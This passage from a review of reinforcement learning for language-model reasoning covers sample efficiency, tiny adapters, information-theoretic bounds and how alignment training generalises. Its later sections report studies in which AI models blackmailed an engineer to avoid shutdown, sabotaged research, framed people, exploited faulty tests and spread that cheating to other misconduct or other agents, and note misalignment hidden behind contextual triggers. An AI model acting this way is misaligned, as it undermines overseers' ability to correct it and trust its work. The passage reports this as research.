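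Replay methods need to limit their use of old answers. Ma and colleagues replayed the answers with the largest rewards or penalties, which made results worse until they also lowered each answer's priority as it aged. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, discard answers beyond a fixed age and add replayed answers to a full batch of new ones. They report better results than GRPO on three sizes of Qwen3.

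Reusing sampled answers for several updates can also reduce accuracy. In a pilot with three random seeds, Singh, Chen and colleagues (*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, 2026) took four clipped updates on each batch instead of one. This lowered GRPO's accuracy by 5.9 points for the same number of generated tokens.

### One problem per update

*Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces sampling further. Its method, DoPR, samples one answer to each of K problems. It scores each problem by a running estimate of how much its reward varies, plus a bonus for problems that it has seldom chosen and on which the policy is uncertain. Only the problem with the highest score gets a full group of G answers. An update therefore takes K + G − 1 answers instead of K × G, or 23 instead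 of 128 for 16 problems and groups of eight.

With 16 training problems, DoPR brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to an average of 49.6% on six tests, the same as GRPO with 1,209 problems. But GRPO reached 48.4% with 16 problems, so DoPR contributed little to the reduction in problems needed. With eight problems, both methods fell to 43% or 44%.

The saving in sampled answers is larger. With 10,000 answers in total, DoPR averaged 46.1% and GRPO 35.2%. With 250,000, they were level.

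Problem selection seems to explain little of DoPR's advantage over GRPO. When Zhang and colleagues removed the selection score, DoPR's average at 10,000 answers fell from 45.7% to 41.6%, but nearly all of the drop came from two small tests, AIME (30 questions) and AMC (40 questions). On the four larger tests, DoPR averaged 50.1% with the score and 49.7% without it, while GRPO averaged 37.8%. The advantage probably comes from making many more updates with the same number of answers, and ordinary GRPO with smaller batches might get much of it too.

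Zhang and colleagues also prove that the number of updates needed grows only logarithmically with the desired improvement ratio. The proof assumes that each update is an unbiased sample from the full set of problems, so it doesn't establish that 16 problems are enough.

### Demonstrations for problems the model can't solve

When the policy fails every attempt at a problem, a demonstration can help, but most methods that add demonstrations to RL use thousands. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) describes FEST, a method that uses 128. The researchers picked these at random from about 46,000 problems with worked solutions and kept only the final answers for the rest.

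Each step combines ordinary GRPO on the answer-only problems with a second term for the 128 demonstrations. The policy answers each demonstrated problem eight times, and training makes the demonstration more probable and the policy's own answers less probable. The strength of this push is proportional to

β / (1 + exp(βd))

where d is how much more log-probability the demonstration has gained since the start of training than the policy's answer has. With β = 0.01, the push falls to about a quarter of its initial strength by the time d reaches 200. This keeps the model from memorising the demonstrations over hundreds of passes. The researchers set β separately for problems on which every attempt fails, for failed attempts at other problems, and for correct answers.

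On six mathematics tests, a version of FEST that uses GRPO for the policy's own answers averaged 42.4%. GRPO averaged 39.8% without the 128 problems and 40.6% when it trained on them using only their final answers. With two other random sets of 128 problems, FEST averaged 41.3% and 41.2%, so its lead over the stronger baseline ranges from about 0.6 to 1.8 points. Without the comparison between the demonstrations and the policy's own answers, FEST averaged 39.9%, almost the same as GRPO without the 128 problems.

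FEST needs fewer expert-written solutions, but it still needs tens of thousands of answer keys, and the second term requires extra sampled answers at every step. The researchers tested it mostly on one Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They found that plain GRPO with a higher learning rate matched ReLIFT, an earlier method trained on the full set of demonstrations.

### Easy problems or a mixture?

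A developer writing new problems has to decide how hard to make them. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) used programs to generate problems about counting numbers, analysing graphs (networks of points and links) and tracking objects on a grid. They had ten models attempt every problem, and called a problem easy if at least two thirds of the models solved it and hard if at most a third did. They trained an adapter for Qwen3-4B on either easy problems or an equal mixture of easy, medium and hard ones.

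| Training set | Untrained | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3% | 21.9% | 40.0% | 44.2% |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3% | 44.2% | 43.4% | 35.5% |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 36.5% |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 34.0% |
| Grid, easy | 26.1% | 49.9% | 56.7% | 53.1% |
| Grid, mixed | 26.1% | 56.6% | 54.3% | 55.7% |

In counting, training on 100 mixed problems matched training on 500 easy ones, which is the source of the claim that mixtures are up to five times as sample-efficient. That factor is very uncertain because each result comes from a single run and the test had only 200 questions. Training on 200 easy problems may have worked just as well. Training on 100 easy problems was also unstable, and the model ended up scoring lower than the untrained model.

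For graph problems, training on easy examples worked better than training on a mixed set. The mixed set contained larger graphs, and the model often reached its token limit before giving a usable answer. A problem can therefore be too hard because of training settings, such as the token limit, as well as the reasoning it requires. Any saving here is in the number of problems needed, which matters most when people have to write them by hand.

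### Do the gains survive fair comparisons?

Singh and colleagues ran the most careful test of difficulty-based selection, using six Qwen and Llama models with up to 4 billion parameters. At each step, they drew 24 problems and used the policy's internal activity to predict its success on each. The policy then trained on the six problems whose predicted success was nearest 0.5, plus two random ones. In a control, it trained on eight random problems from the same 24. All methods generated the same total number of tokens.

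Training on the selected problems beat ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Picking problems at random from the same candidates did not reproduce either gain. The gains shrank to 1.0 and 0.5 points when the time needed for the predictions was counted. The other four models, including both Llama models, showed no significant gain on the same pool of problems.

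Selection increased the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points even where accuracy did not improve, so more signal in each batch doesn't guarantee more learning. The benefit depended on how hard the candidate problems were. Selection helped significantly in four of five settings where the average predicted success was below 0.5, and in none of seven others. When most candidates are too hard, choosing those nearest 0.5 moves training toward easier ones. Targeting a success rate of 0.25 instead of 0.5 removed the gain on both models.

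With selection, the two models reached GRPO's final accuracy in 13% to 15% less training time, well below the 41% average reduction that Sun and colleagues reported. Selection's lead also shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5 when Singh and colleagues doubled the training budget for Qwen3-0.6B. Doubling GRPO's learning rate on that model worked as well as selecting problems and added no computation.

Selecting or reweighting sampled answers did not clearly help in tests on larger models either. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such methods on Qwen2.5-7B, with 12 random seeds each. Ordinary GRPO raised the average score over mathematics, logic and science by 7.8 points. The eight methods ended between 0.9 points below ordinary GRPO and 0.1 above, and no difference was statistically clear. On Llama-3.1-8B, the three methods compared seed by seed all averaged slightly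 below ordinary GRPO, again without a clear difference. These methods act after the policy has generated its answers, so they don't reduce sampling either.

Zhang and colleagues also report that DoPR averaged 24.0% with Llama, against 21.3% for GRPO. But on five of the six tests, DoPR's Llama scores are identical to those of another method in the same table, which suggests a copying error.

Liang and colleagues' results also show that chance can easily make one method look best. The selection method that led after three seeds was behind ordinary GRPO after 12. Sun and colleagues ran each combination three times and Bauer and colleagues ran each once, so differences of a point or two in such studies are weak evidence that one way of choosing problems is better than another.

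## Why can so little feedback change so much?

Choosing problems and sampled answers carefully often raises scores by only a point or two, yet training on a single problem doubled one model's score on MATH-500. That model has 1.5 billion weights, which seems far too many to set correctly from one problem. Researchers have offered three explanations. One is that the feedback contains so little information that a tiny change to the model can store all of it. Another is that tiny changes tend to work on new problems because they leave no room for memorising the training problems. The last is that the pretrained model already has the ability, and training only brings it out. All three could be true, but some have better evidence than others.

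### How much information a reward carries

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, finding out whether one sampled answer is correct provides this many bits:

−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward provides, on average, at most 1 bit of information per attempt at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. If the policy always fails, the reward provides no information.

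The policy wrote the answer itself, so the text of the answer contains no new information about the task, however long it is. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) made this argument precise. The policy gradient for one answer is A · ∇ log π(y|x). For a given policy and answer, only the advantage A depends on the reward, so a pass/fail reward provides at most 1 bit per answer. By comparison, ordinary text contains about 1 bit per token for a trained language model, so a 1,000-token demonstration provides about 1,000 bits.

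The company then compared these amounts with the size of an adapter. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, the smallest standard adapter (rank 1) consists of one column and one row, or 8,192 weights. A rank-1 adapter for all of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights. Earlier research had found that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, so this adapter can store about 6 million bits. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provides at most 320,000 bits, so the adapter can store almost 20 times as much as the rewards can supply.

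If this reasoning is right, the smallest adapter should learn as much from RL as the full model. Thinking Machines Lab tested this on two sets of mathematics problems, trying a range of learning rates for each adapter size. It used Llama because Qwen's pretraining on mathematics makes it harder to see what RL adds. Training a rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as training every weight, within the noise of the runs. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B, the learning curves for different adapter sizes and for full training were almost identical.

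With imitation, by contrast, low-rank adapters learned as fast as the full model for a while and then fell behind. Smaller adapters fell behind sooner, as one would expect if they were running out of capacity. Placement also mattered, since adapters attached only to the model's attention layers did worse than adapters of about the same size attached to its other layers.

The calculation limits how much training can learn from the rewards, but doesn't show that this amount is enough to teach anything. Training on one problem is the extreme case. For the problem about wind on a sail, the answer key "12.8" determines every reward. The key has four characters, or 32 bits in ordinary text encoding, so training can't get more information than that from it, even with 1.6 million sampled answers. The text of the problem, at about a bit per token, adds perhaps another hundred bits. That is too little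 space to write down much mathematics, but it was enough to produce that improvement.

### Training 13 numbers

If RL needs so little room, even 3 million weights may be far more than necessary. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, looked for the smallest update that still works. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

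Here U, Σ and V describe the two directions in which W acts most strongly, and the P's are small random matrices that mix those directions. Training keeps all of these fixed and adjusts only the coefficients v₁ to vᵤ. Many weight matrices share these coefficients, so a few numbers can change the whole network.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 problems of GSM8K, once with GRPO and once by imitating worked solutions.

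| Numbers trained | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after imitation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The whole update consists of 13 numbers of 16 bits each, which is 208 bits, or 26 bytes. The policy answered every problem four times in each of three passes, which produced 90,000 rewards containing at most 90,000 bits. Even this small amount of feedback could therefore provide far more information than the update contains.

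Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation does worse at this size because demonstrations don't indicate which of their parts matter, so the model has to learn the author's wording along with the mathematics. In RL, wording unrelated to correctness earns rewards and penalties about equally often, so its effects cancel out over many answers.

However, detailed feedback can help when the model writes its own answers. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained TinyLoRA adapters by on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained writes the answers and a stronger model gives feedback on every token. After the same number of steps, these adapters earned about 10% more reward than adapters trained directly with RL. The weakness of imitation may come partly from training on text that the model would not have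 written. Morris and colleagues also note that their result might change if the demonstrations came from the model itself.

The size of the headline gain is also doubtful. In a second set of results in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K rather than 76%, and training 13 numbers raises that to 91.8%. The higher baseline comes from another group's evaluation. If that baseline is right, most of the apparent 15-point gain came from something like the prompt or the format of the answers. The evidence for the method is stronger on harder tests. Training 13 numbers raised the average score on six sets of problems from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights, which raised it to 55.2%.

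Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen needs about a tenth as many for the same result. One possible reason they mention is that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

The difference was even wider in a later test on ten models. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train at most four numbers with TinyLoRA in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and none of them improved by more than 1.9 points. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.9 points on MATH-500 with four numbers, 16.9 with 256 and 28.5 with a standard adapter of 81 million weights. So training a few numbers can produce a good part of RL's gains in Qwen, but this does not hold for language models in general.

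With only four numbers to set, RL isn't necessary. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced it with Bayesian optimisation, which tries one setting of the numbers, counts how many of 256 problems the model solves, and uses all the results so far to choose the next setting. On Qwen2.5-7B, this gained 10.3 points with four numbers, compared with GRPO's 6.9. When they measured only the model's most likely answer, the search overtook GRPO's final result after about 2,000 sampled answers (roughly eight settings), averaged over four models, while a typical GRPO run used 101,000. But the gains were small, at 1.6 to 2.6 points, and GRPO had not trained for that measure. The advantage faded with eight or more numbers, and GRPO did better with 256.

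Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much information a pretrained model needs to reach a given score, without using RL. They looked for the shortest program that gets the model to that score. Any prompt, training examples or adapter weights in the program counted toward its length, but standard software libraries did not. The pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%.

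The shortest useful programs were mostly prompts with a few examples. Further progress took much longer programs, and reaching 78.4% required about 1.2 million bits. Smaller models needed longer programs to reach their best performance, and SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, kept improving until its program reached about 6 gigabytes. These figures are upper limits, because shorter programs may exist. They suggest that a small amount of information can get a capable model most of the way to its best performance, but that the last few points may require much more.

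### Do small updates carry over to new problems?

An update can fit the training problems and still fail on others, but there is a mathematical reason to expect this less often when the update is small.

Suppose someone picks an update before seeing any problems and then tests the model on m problems drawn at random. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its score on those problems exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε is at most exp(−2mε²). Training, however, picks the update after seeing the problems, and might pick one that was merely lucky. An update of C bits has 2^C possible values, so the chance that any of them is that lucky is at most 2^C · exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

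ε = √((C · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

The gap between training accuracy and true accuracy therefore grows with the square root of the update's size and shrinks with the square root of the number of problems.

Zhu and colleagues proved a version that applies to RLVR, where the model's answers are themselves random. It belongs to a family of results called PAC-Bayes bounds. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, accuracy on new problems is no lower than accuracy on the training problems minus

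(1 + 1/√n) · √((C · ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

where n is the number of answers sampled for each problem when measuring training accuracy. The term 2 ln C allows for updates of different lengths.

For the 208-bit update, 95% confidence and a large n, the numerator is 144.2 + 10.7 + 3.7, or about 158.5.

| Training problems | Largest gap between training and true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 89 points |
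| 1,000 | 28 points |
| 7,500 | 10 points |
| 100,000 | 3 points |

A model that solved 91% of GSM8K's 7,500 training problems would be nearly certain to solve at least 80% of new problems of the same kind. With only 100 training problems, this guarantee is almost worthless. With one, the formula behind it allows a gap of 890 percentage points between accuracy on the training problem and accuracy on new ones, so it can't explain why training on a single problem works.

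The bound is also uninformative for ordinary adapters. Three million weights of 16 bits each make 48 million bits, and with 7,500 problems the bound only limits the gap to about 4,700 points. Such adapters still improve accuracy on new problems, so something besides their size must be responsible.

To get useful guarantees for real models, Zhu and colleagues had to compress the updates heavily. They trained a standard adapter for Qwen3.5-4B with RL, distilled the result into a TinyLoRA adapter, and rounded each number in it to one of five values. They did this for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy of the models they came from. Their guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 points of their measured accuracy, and 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's accuracy.

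These guarantees required between about 440,000 and 2.5 million problems, so they are of little use to someone with a few hundred. They hold only for new problems from the same source as the training problems. They also require the starting model to be independent of the training problems, which may not be true of Qwen and popular sets such as GSM8K.

A developer can get a guarantee more easily by testing the finished model on new problems. Zhu and colleagues point out that the size of the update then doesn't matter, because training could not have fit the model to those problems. With 1,000 new problems, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between measured and true performance to about 4 points at 95% confidence, compared with 10 points from the 7,500 training problems.

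### Borrowing one token in 25

The bound assumes that training has found a small update that performs well, but it doesn't explain why such an update exists. The most likely reason is that the model had most of the ability before training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by combining a base model with its RL-trained version to generate an answer.

One experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base and a copy trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. On 120 problems from the AIME competitions of 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each, the base model was right 10.0% of the time and the trained model 19.3%. The combined version compared the two models' most likely next tokens at each step. It sampled from the base model when these tokens matched and used the trained model's token when they differed.

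The program used the trained model's token at about 4% of positions. This raised accuracy to 18.4% and recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered all of the gain for this model, 89% for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B. *Sparse but Critical* had reported a similar effect.

The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the 4% that were borrowed came to about 250 tokens per answer. Each borrowed token also influenced everything the base model wrote after it. For example, the combined answers were almost twice as long as the base model's own.

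Every combined answer began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with that word and continue alone, its accuracy rose to 13.2%, a rise equal to 35% of the gain from RL. This figure is uncertain because starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's own accuracy varied by about two points between runs. Still, making the model start its answers with a chosen word may be worth trying before any training.

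The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points. To test whether the benefit came from the trained model's choices or just from no longer sampling at random, the researchers used the base model's most likely token at the same positions. That gave 14.7%, so most of the benefit came from the trained model's choices.

No simple rule reproduced the tokens borrowed from the trained model. The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, often before checking its work, while the base model wrote it 0.3 times. In one successful answer, the borrowed "Wait" came just after the sum 404 + 405 and led to a check for double counting. But forcing the base model to write "Wait" at certain kinds of positions cut its accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

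Making the base model favour its likely answers more strongly didn't work either. Raising its probabilities to the fourth power, a technique called power sampling, gained 2.4 points on MATH-500 but brought no consistent gain on the AIME problems. So the trained model doesn't simply repeat the answers that were already most likely under the base model.

The experiment shows that RL changes few decisions and that the base model can continue competently once those decisions are made. But the trained model had to run at every step to supply them, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model could have made them itself.

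*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes RL as selecting among existing behaviours instead of teaching new capabilities. In four pairs of models, an adapter with less than 0.5% of the base model's parameters was enough to match the RL-trained model's accuracy. This is good evidence that RL makes only a small change to the model. But a small change could still produce a new capability, so the size of the change alone doesn't show whether RL selected an existing behaviour or taught a new one.

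### New abilities or better selection?

Researchers usually approach this dispute by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has a 92% chance of solving it within 256. If RL raises the success rate from 1% to 50%, the model becomes far more useful, but its chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts hardly changes. An improvement that remains even when the model gets many attempts suggests that it can now solve problems it previously couldn't.

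Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on the same 120 problems:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL-trained model | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The RL-trained model starts with almost twice the base model's accuracy but loses that lead by 256 attempts. Yue and others had reported the same pattern in 2025, and concluded that RLVR mainly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach. In the comparisons described earlier, questions that only the trained model could solve made up at most 2% of its successes, which is consistent with that conclusion.

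One objection is that a model can succeed within 256 attempts by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Models don't guess at random, but the base model's answers were more varied than the trained model's, which gives it more chances to reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Luck may therefore explain part of the base model's apparent ability at large k.

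At 256 attempts, the combined version's solve rate was 6.1 points higher than the RL-trained model's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0. Over 16 attempts, the RL-trained model began its answers in only 3 different ways on average, compared with nearly 16 for the base model and about 10 for the combined version. RL seems to have taught the model useful decisions but also made its answers less varied, so some of the benefit doesn't show when there are many attempts. The combined version's solve rate was also 5.9 points higher than the base model's, although that difference could be due to chance.

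Other researchers argue that RL does add abilities if training continues for long enough, or if it teaches a model to combine skills that it previously used separately. The two sides can disagree about the same model because a base model may be able to make every decision a solution requires, yet almost never get them all right in one attempt. Suppose a solution depends on 20 decisions, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It will get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each decision to 95%, the model will solve the problem about 36% of the time.

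RL can't learn to solve a problem directly when only one attempt in a million earns a reward, because it would almost never find that reward. It can learn the same decisions on easier problems that need only a few of them at a time. Every answer has some probability before training, so whether RL creates an ability depends partly on how rare success must be before the ability counts as absent. It also depends on whether the training problems include easier ones that build up to the harder ones.

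Someone with little feedback can use the base model's probability of giving the desired answer to estimate how much must change. Singling out an answer that the model gives with probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits. That is about 3 bits for an answer it gives one time in 10, and 20 bits for one it gives one time in a million. A few bits can therefore change behaviour dramatically, provided the desired behaviour was already fairly common and the same change helps with many prompts. This would explain both GPT-2's change of tone and the scores after training on one problem.

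### Cheap in labels, expensive in computing

RL looks extremely wasteful of compute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares it with pretraining, in which a model learns from every token. Each token provides up to about 16 bits of information at the beginning of pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. In RL, a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass/fail reward, which provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, or a millionth of a bit on tasks that take a million tokens. The essay puts RL's overall disadvantage at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

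If each answer is 10,000 tokens long, collecting 320,000 bits from rewards at one bit per answer would require generating 3.2 billion tokens. At 3 bits per token, pretraining would provide the same number of bits from about 107,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that RL can get rapid results despite its low information rate because every bit of a correct reward concerns the task. Pretraining provides far more bits, but they are mostly about other things. For example, most of what a model learns by predicting a novel is irrelevant to solving an equation. The essay acknowledges that its comparison of information rates is between upper limits. It adds that imitating a model's own successful answers works less well than RL, although imitation gets a signal from every token.

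RL can need few labels but still use computing inefficiently. Training only an adapter helps a little. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that each training pass then takes slightly more than two thirds of the computing of full training, though this doesn't reduce the computing needed to generate the answers.

The number of answers needed to provide one bit of information also depends on how often the policy succeeds. At a success rate of 50%, one answer provides one bit. At 1% it takes about 12 answers, and at one in 10,000 it takes about 680, or 6.8 million tokens if each answer is 10,000 tokens long. Teaching an ability that is far from what the model can already do therefore takes more bits, and each bit takes more answers. Developers often deal with this by first training the model to predict text that resembles the desired behaviour, a stage called mid-training, and starting RL only once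 the model succeeds reasonably often.

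## Does the trained property hold elsewhere, and what else changes?

A few bits of feedback can change a model's behaviour on many prompts, but they don't specify which prompts. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write cheerful text and tested it on new passages similar to the training passages. Their results don't show whether the model would also write cheerful emails, or whether it had become worse at other tasks. Both questions matter more with small training sets, because they cover fewer situations.

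### From chats to agents

Anthropic's Claude 4 models behaved well in ordinary chats but sometimes badly as agents using tools such as email to carry out tasks. In fictional test scenarios, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to the RLHF data meant to make the models helpful and harmless, almost all of which consisted of chats without tools.

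The researchers looked for data that would close the gap, mostly using supervised training because it was quicker to test. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. In one kind of training data, the assistant faced similar dilemmas and did the right thing. In another, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice.

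| Supervised training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that explain the ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The researchers told Claude to think about honesty, rules and uncertainty while generating answers, so that the answers would include reasons, then removed those instructions before training. For the advice data, Claude also rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so the quality of the answers mattered far more than their number. Training on the advice data matched the result from the largest set of test-like dilemmas with about a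 twenty-eighth of the tokens. Claude wrote all of this data, so the advice data reduced the amount of training text needed, not the number of human labels.

The model trained on advice also did best in separate automated audits covering many other situations, while training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour there. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on test-like dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. The training had made the test less useful for detecting misbehaviour, much of which remained.

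Supervised training on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later RL on harmlessness. In a separate RL experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to chat prompts. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the agent scenarios improved slightly faster. A developer with few prompts could vary their format in the same way with little effort.

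### Evidence that training generalises poorly

These successes came after many attempts. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the advice result, which shows that narrow data can generalise widely but gives no reliable way to predict when it will.

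OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found little generalisation in a larger experiment. One copy of the model had supervised training on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose to behave well. These documents totalled 340 million tokens, over 100 times as much text as Anthropic's advice data. Another copy trained on documents about AIs that behaved badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had further supervised training and RLVR on reasoning tasks.

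On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the models trained with good documents, bad documents, and no documents ranked as expected. On more realistic chat tests, the good and bad documents had mostly similar effects, and both models scored at least as well as the one trained without documents. On tests of agents, the models' average scores did not differ significantly. The documents all described similar fictional scenarios, and the later training included nothing about safety, so other documents or later training might work better.

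How training generalises also depends on what the model already associates with the trained behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used supervised training on documents about a model's intended values, then supervised fine-tuning on examples. Two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different documents. In one case, the documents linked certain tastes in cheese to pro-American values, and training on one then produced the other.

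### Rewarding good conduct

The clearest evidence that good behaviour can spread through RL itself comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a standard RL data mixture with conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution, each with criteria for a good answer. Compared with a model trained on the standard mixture using the same amount of compute, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, by 9.1 percentage points on average. It was statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on 3.

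In a stricter experiment, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

To test whether the conversations or the rewards were responsible, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. None of ten representative tests improved significantly, compared with seven when they rewarded the traits, so the conversations alone can't explain the effect.

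The model's refusal rate on ordinary chat requests rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. The model also did better than the baseline on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered, so refusals don't explain the main result. It did at least as well as the baseline on tests of science, mathematics, programming and following instructions. But 5% of an RL run at a large company could be a lot of data, so the experiment doesn't establish that a few hundred prompts would have the same effect.

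### When cheating spreads

Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. In a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, models learned through RL to exploit faulty tests in programming tasks. Around the time they started cheating, they also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and sabotage safety research, although training had not rewarded any of this. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from narrow training "emergent misalignment".

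Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect by using GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on only 103 programming problems. The problems' tests were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution would fail, and the prompt hinted at ways to cheat. After 24 updates, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also scored worse on evaluations of deception, blackmail and framing a colleague, while models trained on a repaired version of the same problems did not.

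The researchers also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. One prompt included the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models still learned to cheat, but they otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. A likely reason is that models learn to associate cheating with other misconduct during pretraining, and using an exploit that the prompt permits need not strengthen that association.

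MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting was the most reliable of the remedies they tested, but a replication at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in its models. *Conditional misalignment*, a 2026 paper, warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so a model may behave well in standard evaluations and badly when the context changes. Repairing the tests the model cheats on is safer than inoculation, which doesn't stop the cheating.

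Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same idea before RL, through supervised training on 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But after the same RL, its average misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. A model's statements about its values can therefore poorly predict how it will behave after further training.

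Cheating can spread between agents without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, showed agents a record of their teammates' work. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen no submissions. A model that learns to exploit a small training set could therefore affect other models working alongside it. The newest models may be less prone to this. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

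### Forgetting other abilities

Training can also damage abilities unrelated to the task, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL with supervised training on the same prompts, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare those that had learned the new task equally well. The RL runs used GRPO with pass/fail rewards and no KL penalty.

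Scores on six general benchmarks barely changed when the model learned the new task with RL, but fell substantially with supervised training. The drop was largest after training on mathematics. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

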